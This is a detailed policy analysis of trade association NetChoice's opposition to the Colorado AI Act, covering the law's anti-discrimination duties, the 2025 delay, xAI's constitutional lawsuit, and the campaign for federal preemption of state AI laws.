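# NetChoice's campaign against the Colorado AI Act and its implementation

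## What the Colorado AI Act required and how NetChoice came to oppose it

NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies in Washington, D.C. In 2025 and 2026 it campaigned against the Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205), a May 2024 state law meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The act never took effect. Colorado's legislature delayed it in 2025, the AI company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, and the legislature replaced it in May 2026. NetChoice signed a coalition letter to the legislature, backed xAI's lawsuit, called for federal law to displace state AI laws (federal preemption) and commented on the rules for the replacement law. Other industry groups had opposed the bill since April 2024, more than a year before NetChoice's earliest known statement on it.

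According to NetChoice's *About Us* page, the association "works to make the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression" and favors limited government. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. Companies like these have two reasons to care about a law like Colorado's, because they sell AI systems to other businesses and use them on their own applicants and customers. NetChoice (2026) described its members to Connecticut legislators as "businesses of all sizes that rely on artificial intelligence technologies".

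Steve DelBianco, NetChoice's president and chief executive, signed the coalition letter on Colorado. According to his biography on the website of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, he has testified at 25 congressional hearings and has a seat on the Private Enterprise Board of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts model bills for state legislators. Patrick Hedger, the director of policy, and Bartlett Cleland, the general counsel, also speak for the association on AI. Besides lobbying, NetChoice has sued Maryland over a digital tax, and Florida and Texas over laws on how social media companies moderate content.

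### What the act required

The legislature passed the bill in four weeks, from April 10 to May 8, 2024. The first version put documentation duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models and required labels on AI-generated content. The version that passed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), dropped both requirements. It covered only "high-risk" systems, except for a general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system if that isn't obvious.

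A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got a job, schooling, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or an essential government service. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The law did not cover spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters or other everyday tools unless someone used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in making one.

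The Act targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a protected characteristic such as age, race or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the law applied regardless of intent, in contrast to laws against intentional discrimination. That contrast is slightly overstated, since parts of US civil rights law already cover unintentional discrimination and the word "unlawful" tied the Act's definition to existing law. The Act made a larger change by imposing duties to look for discrimination before anyone complained of it.

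Suppose a Denver employer with 200 staff buys a tool that ranks résumés, receives 500 applications for a post and interviews the top 20. A recruiter makes the final choice, but the ranking determines who gets an interview, so the tool is a high-risk system. The company that built the tool is the developer, and the employer is the deployer.

The developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also had to give the employer documentation covering the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations, how the developer had tested it for discrimination, and how people should and should not use it. The developer had to publish a statement listing the types of high-risk systems it sold and explaining how it managed their risks. It did not have to disclose trade secrets.

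The employer owed the same reasonable care and had additional duties. It needed a risk-management program, which would be judged against recognized standards such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI framework, with allowance for the employer's size. It had to complete an impact assessment when it began using the tool, every year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the tool's purpose, data and performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against that risk. Separately, the employer had to check once a year that the tool was not discriminating and publish its own statement on its website.

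Before the decision, the employer also had to tell applicants that an AI system would play a part in it, and describe the system in plain language. It had to give each rejected applicant the principal reasons, including how much the tool had contributed, what data it had used and where the data came from. Rejected applicants could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In the example, one vacancy could lead to 480 explanations and as many appeals. Software could produce most of the explanations, but people would have to handle the appeals.

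If the employer found that the tool had unlawfully discriminated against applicants over 50 by marking them down, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the employer also sent the developer a credible report, the developer had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other known customer.

An employer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the tool on its own data, kept to the intended uses and gave applicants access to any comparable impact assessment from the developer. It still had to use reasonable care, provide notices and explanations, and allow appeals. The law treated insurers as compliant if they were already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms, and banks if their regulators imposed equivalent requirements. It also exempted many systems with federal approval.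 Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, by treating a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. A rejected applicant could not sue under the act but could still bring claims under other discrimination laws. Companies had two protections in an enforcement action. If a company had met the act's specific duties and the attorney general's rules, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to rebut that presumption. A company also had a defense if it found and cured a violation through testing, user feedback or internal review while following a recognized risk framework. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, had called "reasonable care" vague in written testimony. The presumption reasonably addressed much of that complaint,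 but the attorney general had not yet written any rules when the act was signed, so companies could not know everything they would have to do to qualify.

### The sponsors' case and the governor's doubts

Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored the bill with Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel. In Manny for Colorado's press release *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), Rutinel spoke of keeping past racism, sexism and ableism from passing into the future through "hidden and powerful algorithms". Much of the case for the bill was that such algorithms are hidden. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, had told senators in April that people often do not know that AI is evaluating them, so they cannot use their rights under existing law.

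Rodriguez also meant the bill as a model for other states. He worked with Connecticut senator James Maroney on identical bills, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Near the end of the session, Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, and Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his bill and going ahead alone. He went ahead, and the Colorado House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate gave its final approval 28 to 7.

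Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had built internet businesses in the 1990s, signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024. In his signing letter, he warned that a "complex compliance regime" and state rules applied "in a patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation and competition. He asked the legislature to amend the law before it took effect if Congress had not set a national rule by then. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes him as hoping that the law "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level".

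On June 13, within a month of the law's enactment, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, promised to revise it (State of Colorado, 2024). They proposed to narrow the definition of AI systems, shift the burden from small deployers to developers, and replace advance disclosure with investigation after the fact. They said they were open to delay. They also made the "patchwork" complaint that NetChoice later repeated often. This timing matters for any claim about NetChoice's influence, because the state's leaders had agreed to reopen the law before NetChoice is known to have said anything about it.

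### Who fought the bill in 2024

The bill drew broad opposition, not all of it from business. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, urged senators on April 15 to reject it. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 24, BSA (2024), which represents business software companies, praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses and the attorney general's exclusive power to enforce it, but asked the committee to strike the duty to report discrimination and the section on general-purpose models. The final act kept the reporting duty but dropped the section on general-purpose models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, in testimony filed alongside BSA's, objected that key parts of the bill followed model legislation from Workday, a maker of hiring software, "almost verbatim". It asked for stronger notices and for explanations of adverse decisions, and the final act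 contained versions of both.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists both the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, as opponents of the bill at the House committee hearing on May 4. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favor of amending it. A count of opponents therefore includes both people who thought the bill too burdensome and people who thought it too weak. A union consultant who testified against the bill at that hearing praised the law in the sponsors' press release a month later.

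Bloomberg Government reported that some tech companies and several industry groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, urged Polis to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) requested a veto on May 7, a day before final passage, objecting that nobody had first analyzed where existing law fell short. Marshall (2024), writing for Chamber of Progress, wanted Polis to strengthen Colorado's civil rights statutes instead, so that the same rules would apply online and offline. After the signing, sixteen organizations, including TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), sent the governor a letter dated May 24, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (AFSA, 2024). They argued that lawmakers had rushed the bill, that discrimination law already protected Coloradans regardless of the technology used, and that Connecticut's retreat had left Colorado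 an outlier. They also conceded that the twin bills had been a "valiant attempt" to avoid a patchwork.

### NetChoice's place in it

NetChoice did not sign the May 24 letter, and the House witness list does not name it. It is also absent from the long list of lobbying registrations copied in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though several of its members appear there. Google and Expedia registered to seek amendments, while Amazon and Meta had some lobbyists seeking amendments and others only monitoring the bill. These registrations show the companies' own positions, which were not necessarily NetChoice's.

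NetChoice's absence from the register is only weak evidence that it did not lobby, because Chamber of Progress is also missing and certainly did. A search found no NetChoice statement on the Colorado bill from 2024, but this does not prove that there was none, because the Senate committee's file of written testimony is long and trade associations also work through private meetings and calls.

Cleland (2024) set out NetChoice's general view of such laws in testimony to a Wisconsin legislative committee on October 15, five months after Polis signed the act. He did not mention Colorado. He argued that AI "is just a tool" and that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act already constrain its use in hiring, lending and housing. He said legislators should fill "discrete gaps" and avoid "a redundant layer of AI law".

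The argument is partly right about the résumé tool. An employer whose software unlawfully screened out older applicants would be breaking discrimination law with or without the Colorado AI Act. But enforcing that law generally depends on someone noticing the discrimination, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know about the ranking has little reason to suspect it. The act's notices, explanations and yearly checks addressed that gap, so they were hardly redundant. Cleland came close to conceding this when he included among his principles for trustworthy AI that organizations should disclose their use of it, and that more context "may be warranted" where AI materially shapes outcomes for consumers. Unlike the act's sponsors, however, he preferred guidelines, incentives and voluntary initiatives to mandates.

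The earliest NetChoice statement found on the act is an August 2025 coalition letter that DelBianco signed. Caldara, Chilson and colleagues (2025) sent it to the legislature for a special session. They asked for a brief pause and a narrower law, and repeated that current law already protects consumers "in most cases".

### Timeline

- May 17, 2024: Polis signs the Colorado AI Act, with most duties to start on February 1, 2026.
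- August 2025: The legislature, in special session, moves the start to June 30, 2026.
- April 2026: xAI sues to block the act.
- May 14, 2026: Polis signs the replacement law, SB 26-189, with Rodriguez again a sponsor, as reported in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).
- January 1, 2027: The replacement law is due to take effect.

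## The 2025 push to delay the law

The June 2024 promise to revise the act led first to a task force, chaired by Rodriguez, of legislators, officials and people from business, labor and civil-rights groups. TechNet, BSA, Amazon and Google gave presentations to it in late 2024. NetChoice is not on the list of presenters. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, recommended little beyond more talks. Members saw apparent consensus only on "a handful of relatively minor" changes. Industry and public-interest groups firmly disagreed on the larger questions, including what made a system a "substantial factor" in a decision and whether to keep the duty of reasonable care.

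### The failed rewrite of May 2025

Rodriguez tried to rewrite the act anyway. He introduced Senate Bill 25-318 on April 28, nine days before the regular session ended, according to the bill's official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025).

The bill's text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), made substantial concessions to business. It removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, moved the main start date to January 1, 2027, and excused young, small developers from some disclosures. It also limited appeals by excluding "competitive" decisions, in which one person's success means another's rejection. In the earlier example of a Denver employer that rejects 480 applicants for one post, most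 of them would have lost the right to appeal once someone else had the job. The bill also made a concession to consumer groups by requiring employers and other deployers to assess their systems for breaches of labor, privacy and consumer law as well as for discrimination.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists no witness in favor of the bill at the Senate hearing on May 5. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it, TechNet asked for amendments, and the Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral. Critics still found the definition of a consequential decision too broad and the notices too intrusive, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. Rodriguez himself moved to kill the bill, and the committee agreed by a vote of 5 to 2.

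In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025), the state's chief enforcer of the act, called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it before the session ended. He favored moving impact assessments from deployers to developers, exempting startups, and perhaps requiring deployers only to disclose their use of AI. He also warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. Simon recounts in *Colorado's AI Act* that a last attempt to postpone the act failed when Titone, one of its original sponsors, filibustered.

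NetChoice is not on the witness list for SB 25-318, and a search found no position from it on the bill. It was active in Denver that session, though, and says Hedger testified against SB 25-086, a bill on children's online safety.

NetChoice also fought a similar AI bill in Virginia, HB 2094. In a letter urging Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto it, NetChoice objected that the bill followed a restrictive European Union model that had harmed technology and growth. Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. The European comparison would have been weaker against Colorado's act, which covers far fewer uses of AI than the EU's law. A veto was also no longer possible in Colorado, where the act was already law.

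### The coalition letter

On August 21, 2025, the first day of a special session, DelBianco and 19 others asked Colorado's policymakers to postpone the act. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, led the effort, according to *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law* in Complete Colorado, a news site the institute publishes. TechFreedom's posted copy, *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), lists the signatories. Most came from free-market think tanks and advocacy groups, including the Abundance Institute, the R Street Institute and ALEC Action. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) were the two national technology trade associations on the list. A few small companies also signed, but the main Colorado business groups, which were negotiating for themselves, did not.

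The signatories asked for the act to start in August 2027, 18 months later than planned, so that legislators could debate changes and the attorney general could write detailed rules. They also wanted to "tune the scope, triggers, and safe harbors" of the act while keeping its goal of preventing unfair decisions. The delay, which they called a "short pause", was six months longer than the one Weiser had recommended in May.

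They did not ask for repeal, and a search found no separate NetChoice call for it in 2025. Titone doubted that the industry as a whole wanted a better law. Rocky Mountain Voice quotes her as saying the industry was "more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether".

### Testing the letter's arguments

The signatories' strongest complaint was about unclear definitions, because the state's own agencies could not agree on what the act covered. In 2024 the Judicial Department assumed that it applied to any work completed within an electronic system and not by a human. On that reading, the department needed $673,957 and 7.6 full-time posts in the first year. The legislature's analysts read the definition more narrowly and budgeted nothing (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *Final Fiscal Note*, 2024). A year later the department asked for seven posts and received half a post, for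 probation software that gives people risk scores. Agencies still disagreed in August 2025 about which systems the act covered, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025).

The letter overstated the task force's support. It cited the task force on the need to clarify both "consequential decisions" and "substantial factor", and claimed a consensus on streamlining assessments. The task force thought agreement on "consequential decisions" was achievable with more time, but it could make no substantive recommendation on "substantial factor" because the two sides disagreed even about whether to change it. On the timing of assessments, people agreed that there was a problem but not on the details of a solution.

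Labor, consumer and civil-rights groups resisted a narrower definition because they thought companies could use it to avoid disclosure. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and ten other groups had made this case earlier in a slide presentation, the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, using the example of a New York City ordinance on hiring software. The ordinance applies only when the software effectively replaces or dominates human judgment. An employer can say that a score was one factor among many, decide that the ordinance does not apply, and disclose nothing. Outsiders then can't challenge the decision because they don't know about it. The groups cited research finding that companies had almost entirely ignored the ordinance. Colorado could have made its definition clearer without narrowing it, but the signatories of the letter seeking changes wanted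 both.

Their warning about "everyday, low-risk tools" is harder to support from the act's text. The act already exempted a list of such tools unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. SB 25-318 would have added software for managing meeting schedules and tracking inventory to the list, subject to the same condition. The longer list would therefore have done little to clarify which tools the act covered, since that still depended on the meaning of "substantial factor". Weiser gave the complaint some support by observing that AI is increasingly difficult to separate from ordinary software. An employer might not know that an update had added AI to a program it already used for hiring.

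The complaint about recurring paperwork was accurate, and Weiser agreed that the impact assessments could be costly, but it is much less clear how costly. The signatories gave no figures and attributed their warning about overwhelmed hiring departments to unnamed "legal experts". The state's figures are little help because they concern government agencies. The probation post cost about $67,000 a year, and no other agency had received money specifically for the act, partly because agencies had to request it through the normal budget process.

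The letter also stressed the burden on small and mid-sized businesses without mentioning the act's partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees. The ACLU of Colorado and its allies thought that threshold was too generous, since other civil-rights and labor laws exempt only much smaller employers. The letter's argument about burden is stronger for small developers, because a five-person startup selling a résumé-ranking tool had no comparable exemption. A company with 60 employees that bought the tool had none either.

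Two of the signatories' economic arguments partly conflict. They predicted that Colorado companies would lose ground to competitors in states with lighter rules, but they also warned that businesses elsewhere would have to follow Colorado's rules. The act applied to anyone doing business in Colorado, so an out-of-state lender with Colorado customers would have had the same duties toward them as a lender in Denver. A Colorado company would have been at a disadvantage mainly against firms that did no business in the state. The act would have affected businesses elsewhere, but its supporters could count that as a benefit, since Rodriguez had intended it as a model for other states.

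The labor and civil-rights groups partly agreed with the claim that current law protects consumers "in most cases". They noted that discrimination law already forbids discriminatory outcomes whether or not a company took care to avoid them. They worried that a mere duty of care would suggest a laxer standard for algorithms, and they wanted Colorado to ban the sale and use of discriminatory systems outright. They disagreed with the letter's signatories about enforcement. In their view, companies have good reasons to hide automated decisions, because the public dislikes such decisions and disclosure invites legal scrutiny. They therefore wanted stronger notices and a right for consumers to sue.

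### The special session

Polis had called the session mainly to close a state budget gap of about $750 million. Andrews reports in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* that his call also covered "addressing the fiscal and implementation impact" of the AI act. Legislators introduced four competing bills.

| Bill and lead sponsors | Original proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
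| SB25B-004 (Rodriguez, Titone) | Replace the act with simpler disclosure duties and make developers and deployers jointly liable | Became a delay to June 30, 2026 |
| HB25B-1008 (Lindstedt, Carter) | Replace the act with a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and rely on existing consumer and discrimination law | Shrank to a delay to October 1, 2026, then died in the House |
| HB25B-1009 (Weinberg) | Limit the act to fewer uses and delay it to August 1, 2027 | Sponsor withdrew it on August 21 |
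| SB25B-008 (Baisley) | Repeal the act and declare that discrimination law applies whatever the technology | Committee rejected it on August 21 |

Oduro (2025) writes in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* that business and technology groups favored HB25B-1008, while consumer advocates backed SB25B-004. Oduro, who works on policy at the research institute Data & Society, testified for SB25B-004. HB25B-1009, the only bill with the date that NetChoice and its allies wanted, lasted less than a day. The repeal bill lost 3 to 2. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) lists no witnesses, so as far as the record shows, NetChoice did not testify for the repeal bill.

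NetChoice did testify against Rodriguez's rewrite. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses in favor, 14 who wanted amendments, two who were neutral and three opposed, including Amy Bos of NetChoice. TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the CCIA took a softer position and asked for amendments. A search did not find the text of Bos's testimony, so her reasons are unknown. The Consumer Choice Center, which also signed the letter, opposed the bill in *Colorado Risks Another Misstep on AI Rules* because it would extend compliance burdens beyond AI to most consumer technology. Bos may have made a similar case. She was opposing the original rewrite, since the bill did not become a simple delay until four days later.

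The committee passed the rewrite 4 to 3, and negotiations continued through the weekend. By Sunday night Rodriguez believed he had a deal. Wilson reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law* that the deal would have simplified disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Rodriguez had also dropped a requirement to tell rejected people which 20 personal characteristics had most influenced the decision.

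The deal collapsed over liability. Under joint and several liability, either company can be held responsible for all of a harm that both helped cause. If a ranking tool discriminated because an employer had set it up badly, the developer could have had to pay all the damages. The bill at first included safe harbors, which would have protected companies in some circumstances. According to Simon, Rodriguez removed them during the Senate debate, then withdrew the liability provision too late to save the deal. Rodriguez blamed the largest companies, telling the Senate, "Big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability," as quoted in the Colorado Capitol News Alliance's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). BSA said only that the proposal "fell short". A developer could reasonably object to paying for a customer's mistakes. The safe harbors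 were meant to cover at least some of these cases, so removing them strengthened the industry's objection.

On Monday, August 25, Rodriguez replaced the whole rewrite of the law with a new start date. Titone took her name off the bill in protest. The House first voted for October 1, 2026, and then accepted the Senate's date of June 30 (National Law Review, *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act*, 2025). Polis signed the bill on August 28. The CCIA wrote to him in support, welcoming "more time to work on the legislation" in a statement (CCIA, 2025).

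### Who negotiated, and what they got

More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver count that Simon cites. News reports describe talks among Democratic legislators, the technology industry, consumer advocates and unions. They quote the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and BSA, but do not mention NetChoice. NetChoice is also missing from the long list of lobbying registrations for the rival House bill in FastDemocracy's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (2025). Google was registered as seeking amendments, and Amazon and Meta as monitoring the bill. NetChoice may have worked through its members or in private. Its only documented actions in the special session were one signature and one committee appearance, both on the first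 day.

The legislature granted a five-month delay instead of the 18 months the letter had requested, and it changed none of the act's duties. Simon concludes that this was not a victory for the industry, since Rodriguez had already offered a three-month delay. Oduro saw a win for the technology lobby, which had gained another legislative session to weaken or repeal the act. Her reading has held up better, because the new date fell after the 2026 session, and legislators used that session to replace the act before any company had to comply with it.

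## The xAI lawsuit and the case for federal preemption

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court in Denver. The Colorado AI Act was due to take effect in less than three months, and no legislator had yet introduced a bill that session to change it. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) said that employers can use the company's chatbot, Grok, to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting. On that reading, Grok was a high-risk system and xAI was a developer facing penalties of $20,000 per violation. xAI made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, and asked the court to stop Weiser from enforcing the act against it.

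NetChoice praised the suit in a press release, where Hedger urged the court to halt an "unconstitutional power grab". NetChoice is not a party to the case, and the docket showed no filing from it as of November 16. Hedger did not describe xAI as a member in the release, but he did in July 31 comments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that quoted the lawsuit at length (NetChoice, 2026). A search did not find the date xAI joined. The social network X, which xAI bought in 2025, was already a member in January 2026, so NetChoice had a tie to the company before the suit.

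### How the case came to a halt

On April 24, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government enter a lawsuit about equal protection if the US attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Weiser did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the department to join the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

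The department argued that the act was itself discriminatory because employers and other deployers would adjust their systems' results by race or sex to avoid liability, before any court had found anything unlawful. It also objected to an exemption in the act for using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The argument about pressure on employers is the more serious one, because the exemption allowed companies to do this without requiring it. Law firms disagree about whether the department also claimed that the act compelled speech. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that claim, while Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* mentions only equal protection.

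Also on April 24, xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later in a *Minute Order* (2026). xAI must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Weiser may not open an investigation or any other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law from the 2026 session.

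Chung approved terms that Weiser had accepted and did not rule on the merits. McDermott's headline says that a federal court "blocks" enforcement, which could wrongly suggest that xAI had won something on the merits. The order's wording is not limited to xAI and appears to protect every company, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI.

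The pause made little practical difference to the original act, which never took effect. It could matter more for the replacement law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Weiser must adopt some of that law's rules by then. If he takes until the last day, xAI will have until January 29 to file its request, and the state will not be able to enforce the law against companies until two weeks after a ruling. Chung reasoned that the pause would not harm anyone outside the case. That will be harder to accept in January than it was in April, when neither law applied to anyone, because only the attorney general can enforce the replacement law.

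Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser's office had set an October 26 hearing on the proposed rules. By November 16, the docket still showed no request for an injunction and no answer from Colorado.

### Is building an AI system a form of editing?

NetChoice took its First Amendment argument from a case of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the association's challenges to Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. NetChoice reasoned from that case as follows:

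1. The First Amendment protects the editorial choices of private companies.
2. Developers make such choices at every stage of building an AI system.
3. The Colorado act would have forced them to fit their systems' outputs to the state's views on "fairness", which is compelled speech.
4. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass the strictest constitutional test, and this one would fail.

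xAI gave the second step some detail. Its engineers decide which sources go into the data that Grok learns from and which to leave out, much as an editor decides what to print.

*Moody* supports the first step but doesn't settle the others. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services the laws covered, and it struck down neither state's law. The majority said that a company is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed according to its own standards. But it was discussing products like Facebook's News Feed and did not decide whether training an AI model is also expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a person has made an expressive choice at all if a platform leaves it to an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful.

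The argument fits some uses of AI much better than others. A person who asks Grok about a war gets an answer to read, and xAI's choices shape that answer roughly as an editor's would. But an employer uses a résumé score to decide whom to interview, and discrimination law has long governed that decision. The act's main duties were aimed at uses like résumé scoring. It exempted chatbots that answer questions, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but only if their usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content. xAI has a fair objection to that condition, because it tied an exemption to a rule about content. xAI can also argue that it trains one general-purpose model, so a change made to satisfy hiring rules could alter Grok's answers on other subjects.

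The act's disclosure duties raise a separate question because a state can require some factual statements about products without meeting the strictest test. In xAI's challenge to a California law on AI transparency, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amicus Brief* argued for a relaxed standard for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. A description of a hiring tool's training data and known limitations would fit that standard well. A statement about the tool's risks of algorithmic discrimination is harder to classify because xAI disputes Colorado's definition of the term.

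NetChoice's history in court also suggests why a member's lawsuit was useful to it. The privacy group EPIC reads *Moody* as requiring challengers to build a detailed factual record, according to its *Amicus Briefs*. It argued in a California case that NetChoice had not explained how its members' feeds work. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court held that NetChoice could not challenge California's rules on personalized feeds on its members' behalf without more information and the participation of individual members. That court's rulings don't bind judges in Colorado, but xAI can describe its own product and costs, which a trade association often can't.

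### Does the act regulate the rest of the country?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that this power limits what states may do even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, and it may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that clearly outweighs the local benefit. NetChoice said Colorado had violated this doctrine by regulating developers with no presence in the state if their systems affected "a single Colorado resident". If every state did the same, developers would face 50 conflicting sets of rules.

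The act applied only to developers and deployers "doing business in this state", so affecting one Colorado resident was not enough to bring a company under it. The best evidence of this is xAI's own complaint. xAI has no offices in Colorado, but it said that the act covered it "because it does business in Colorado", where it has business customers and many registered Grok users.

NetChoice's complaint has some merit. Once a company did business in Colorado, its duties applied to decisions about Colorado residents no matter where it made those decisions. A Texas company with a Denver branch would have owed a notice to a Colorado resident who applied for a job in Houston.

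Even so, the Supreme Court has made this kind of objection hard to win. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Most of the affected farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating them. The Court held that practical effects in other states do not make a state law almost automatically invalid. It distinguished such laws from those that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state, but xAI is connected to Colorado through its customers there. The act also imposed the same requirements on Colorado companies as on out-of-state ones.

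xAI's remaining claim is that the burden on interstate commerce far outweighs any benefit to Colorado. The pork producers lost on that ground too, although the justices disagreed about why and most of them wanted to keep the balancing test. xAI would need evidence of what compliance costs and how far other states' rules conflict with Colorado's, not just a description of state laws as a "patchwork."

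Colorado has not replied to these arguments in court. Weiser's answer was due on June 12, but the pause removed that deadline, and a search found no reply from him elsewhere. Defending the act would have been awkward for him because xAI's lawyers could quote him calling it "really problematic", although a badly designed law can still be constitutional.

The replacement law removes much of what the two sides disputed. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, note that it drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Without that duty, it is much harder to argue that Colorado is forcing developers to adopt its idea of fairness. The new law still requires disclosures, and McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it. The April order allows xAI to amend its complaint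 to do so.

### From a moratorium to an executive order

A win for xAI would remove only Colorado's law, but NetChoice had been asking Congress to address all state AI laws since well before the lawsuit. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also specify which state laws it displaces. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. NetChoice wrote to the Senate in support of what it called a "temporary pause", arguing that startups could not cope with 50 regulatory systems and that the federal government needed time to develop a national one. The House bill, however, did not require Congress to have a national standard ready even after ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1. Seven weeks later, DelBianco signed the coalition letter asking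 Colorado to delay its law.

NetChoice then took a less direct approach. In *Comment for the Record*, Hedger (2025) pointed out to the White House science office on October 27 that the Colorado act relied on the AI framework of NIST, the federal standards agency. He objected to the framework's references to diversity, climate change and misinformation, and urged the administration to proceed with a revision it had already ordered. Without a moratorium, he wrote, a revised framework could reduce the differences among state laws.

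This was a clever idea, because federal officials could have changed what compliance meant in Colorado without a vote by the state legislature or Congress. But it would have worked only in part. NIST could not have removed the duty of reasonable care or the yearly impact assessments, because the statute itself required them, and the act also recognized other frameworks. The replacement law has since dropped the requirement for a risk-management program.

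NetChoice's *Congress: Support President Trump’s Golden Age Agenda*, a post apparently from late 2025, again called for a federal pause and used Colorado as a warning. NetChoice cited a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate of 713,000 lost jobs by 2030 and said that "a single state's policy choice" could slow national productivity. But the Chamber's estimate assumes the whole country adopts Colorado's approach, so it does not measure the effect of Colorado's law alone. The association also said that states should remain free to protect consumers and children from abuses of AI during the pause, but it did not explain how to tell such laws apart from Colorado's, which legislators had passed as a consumer protection law.

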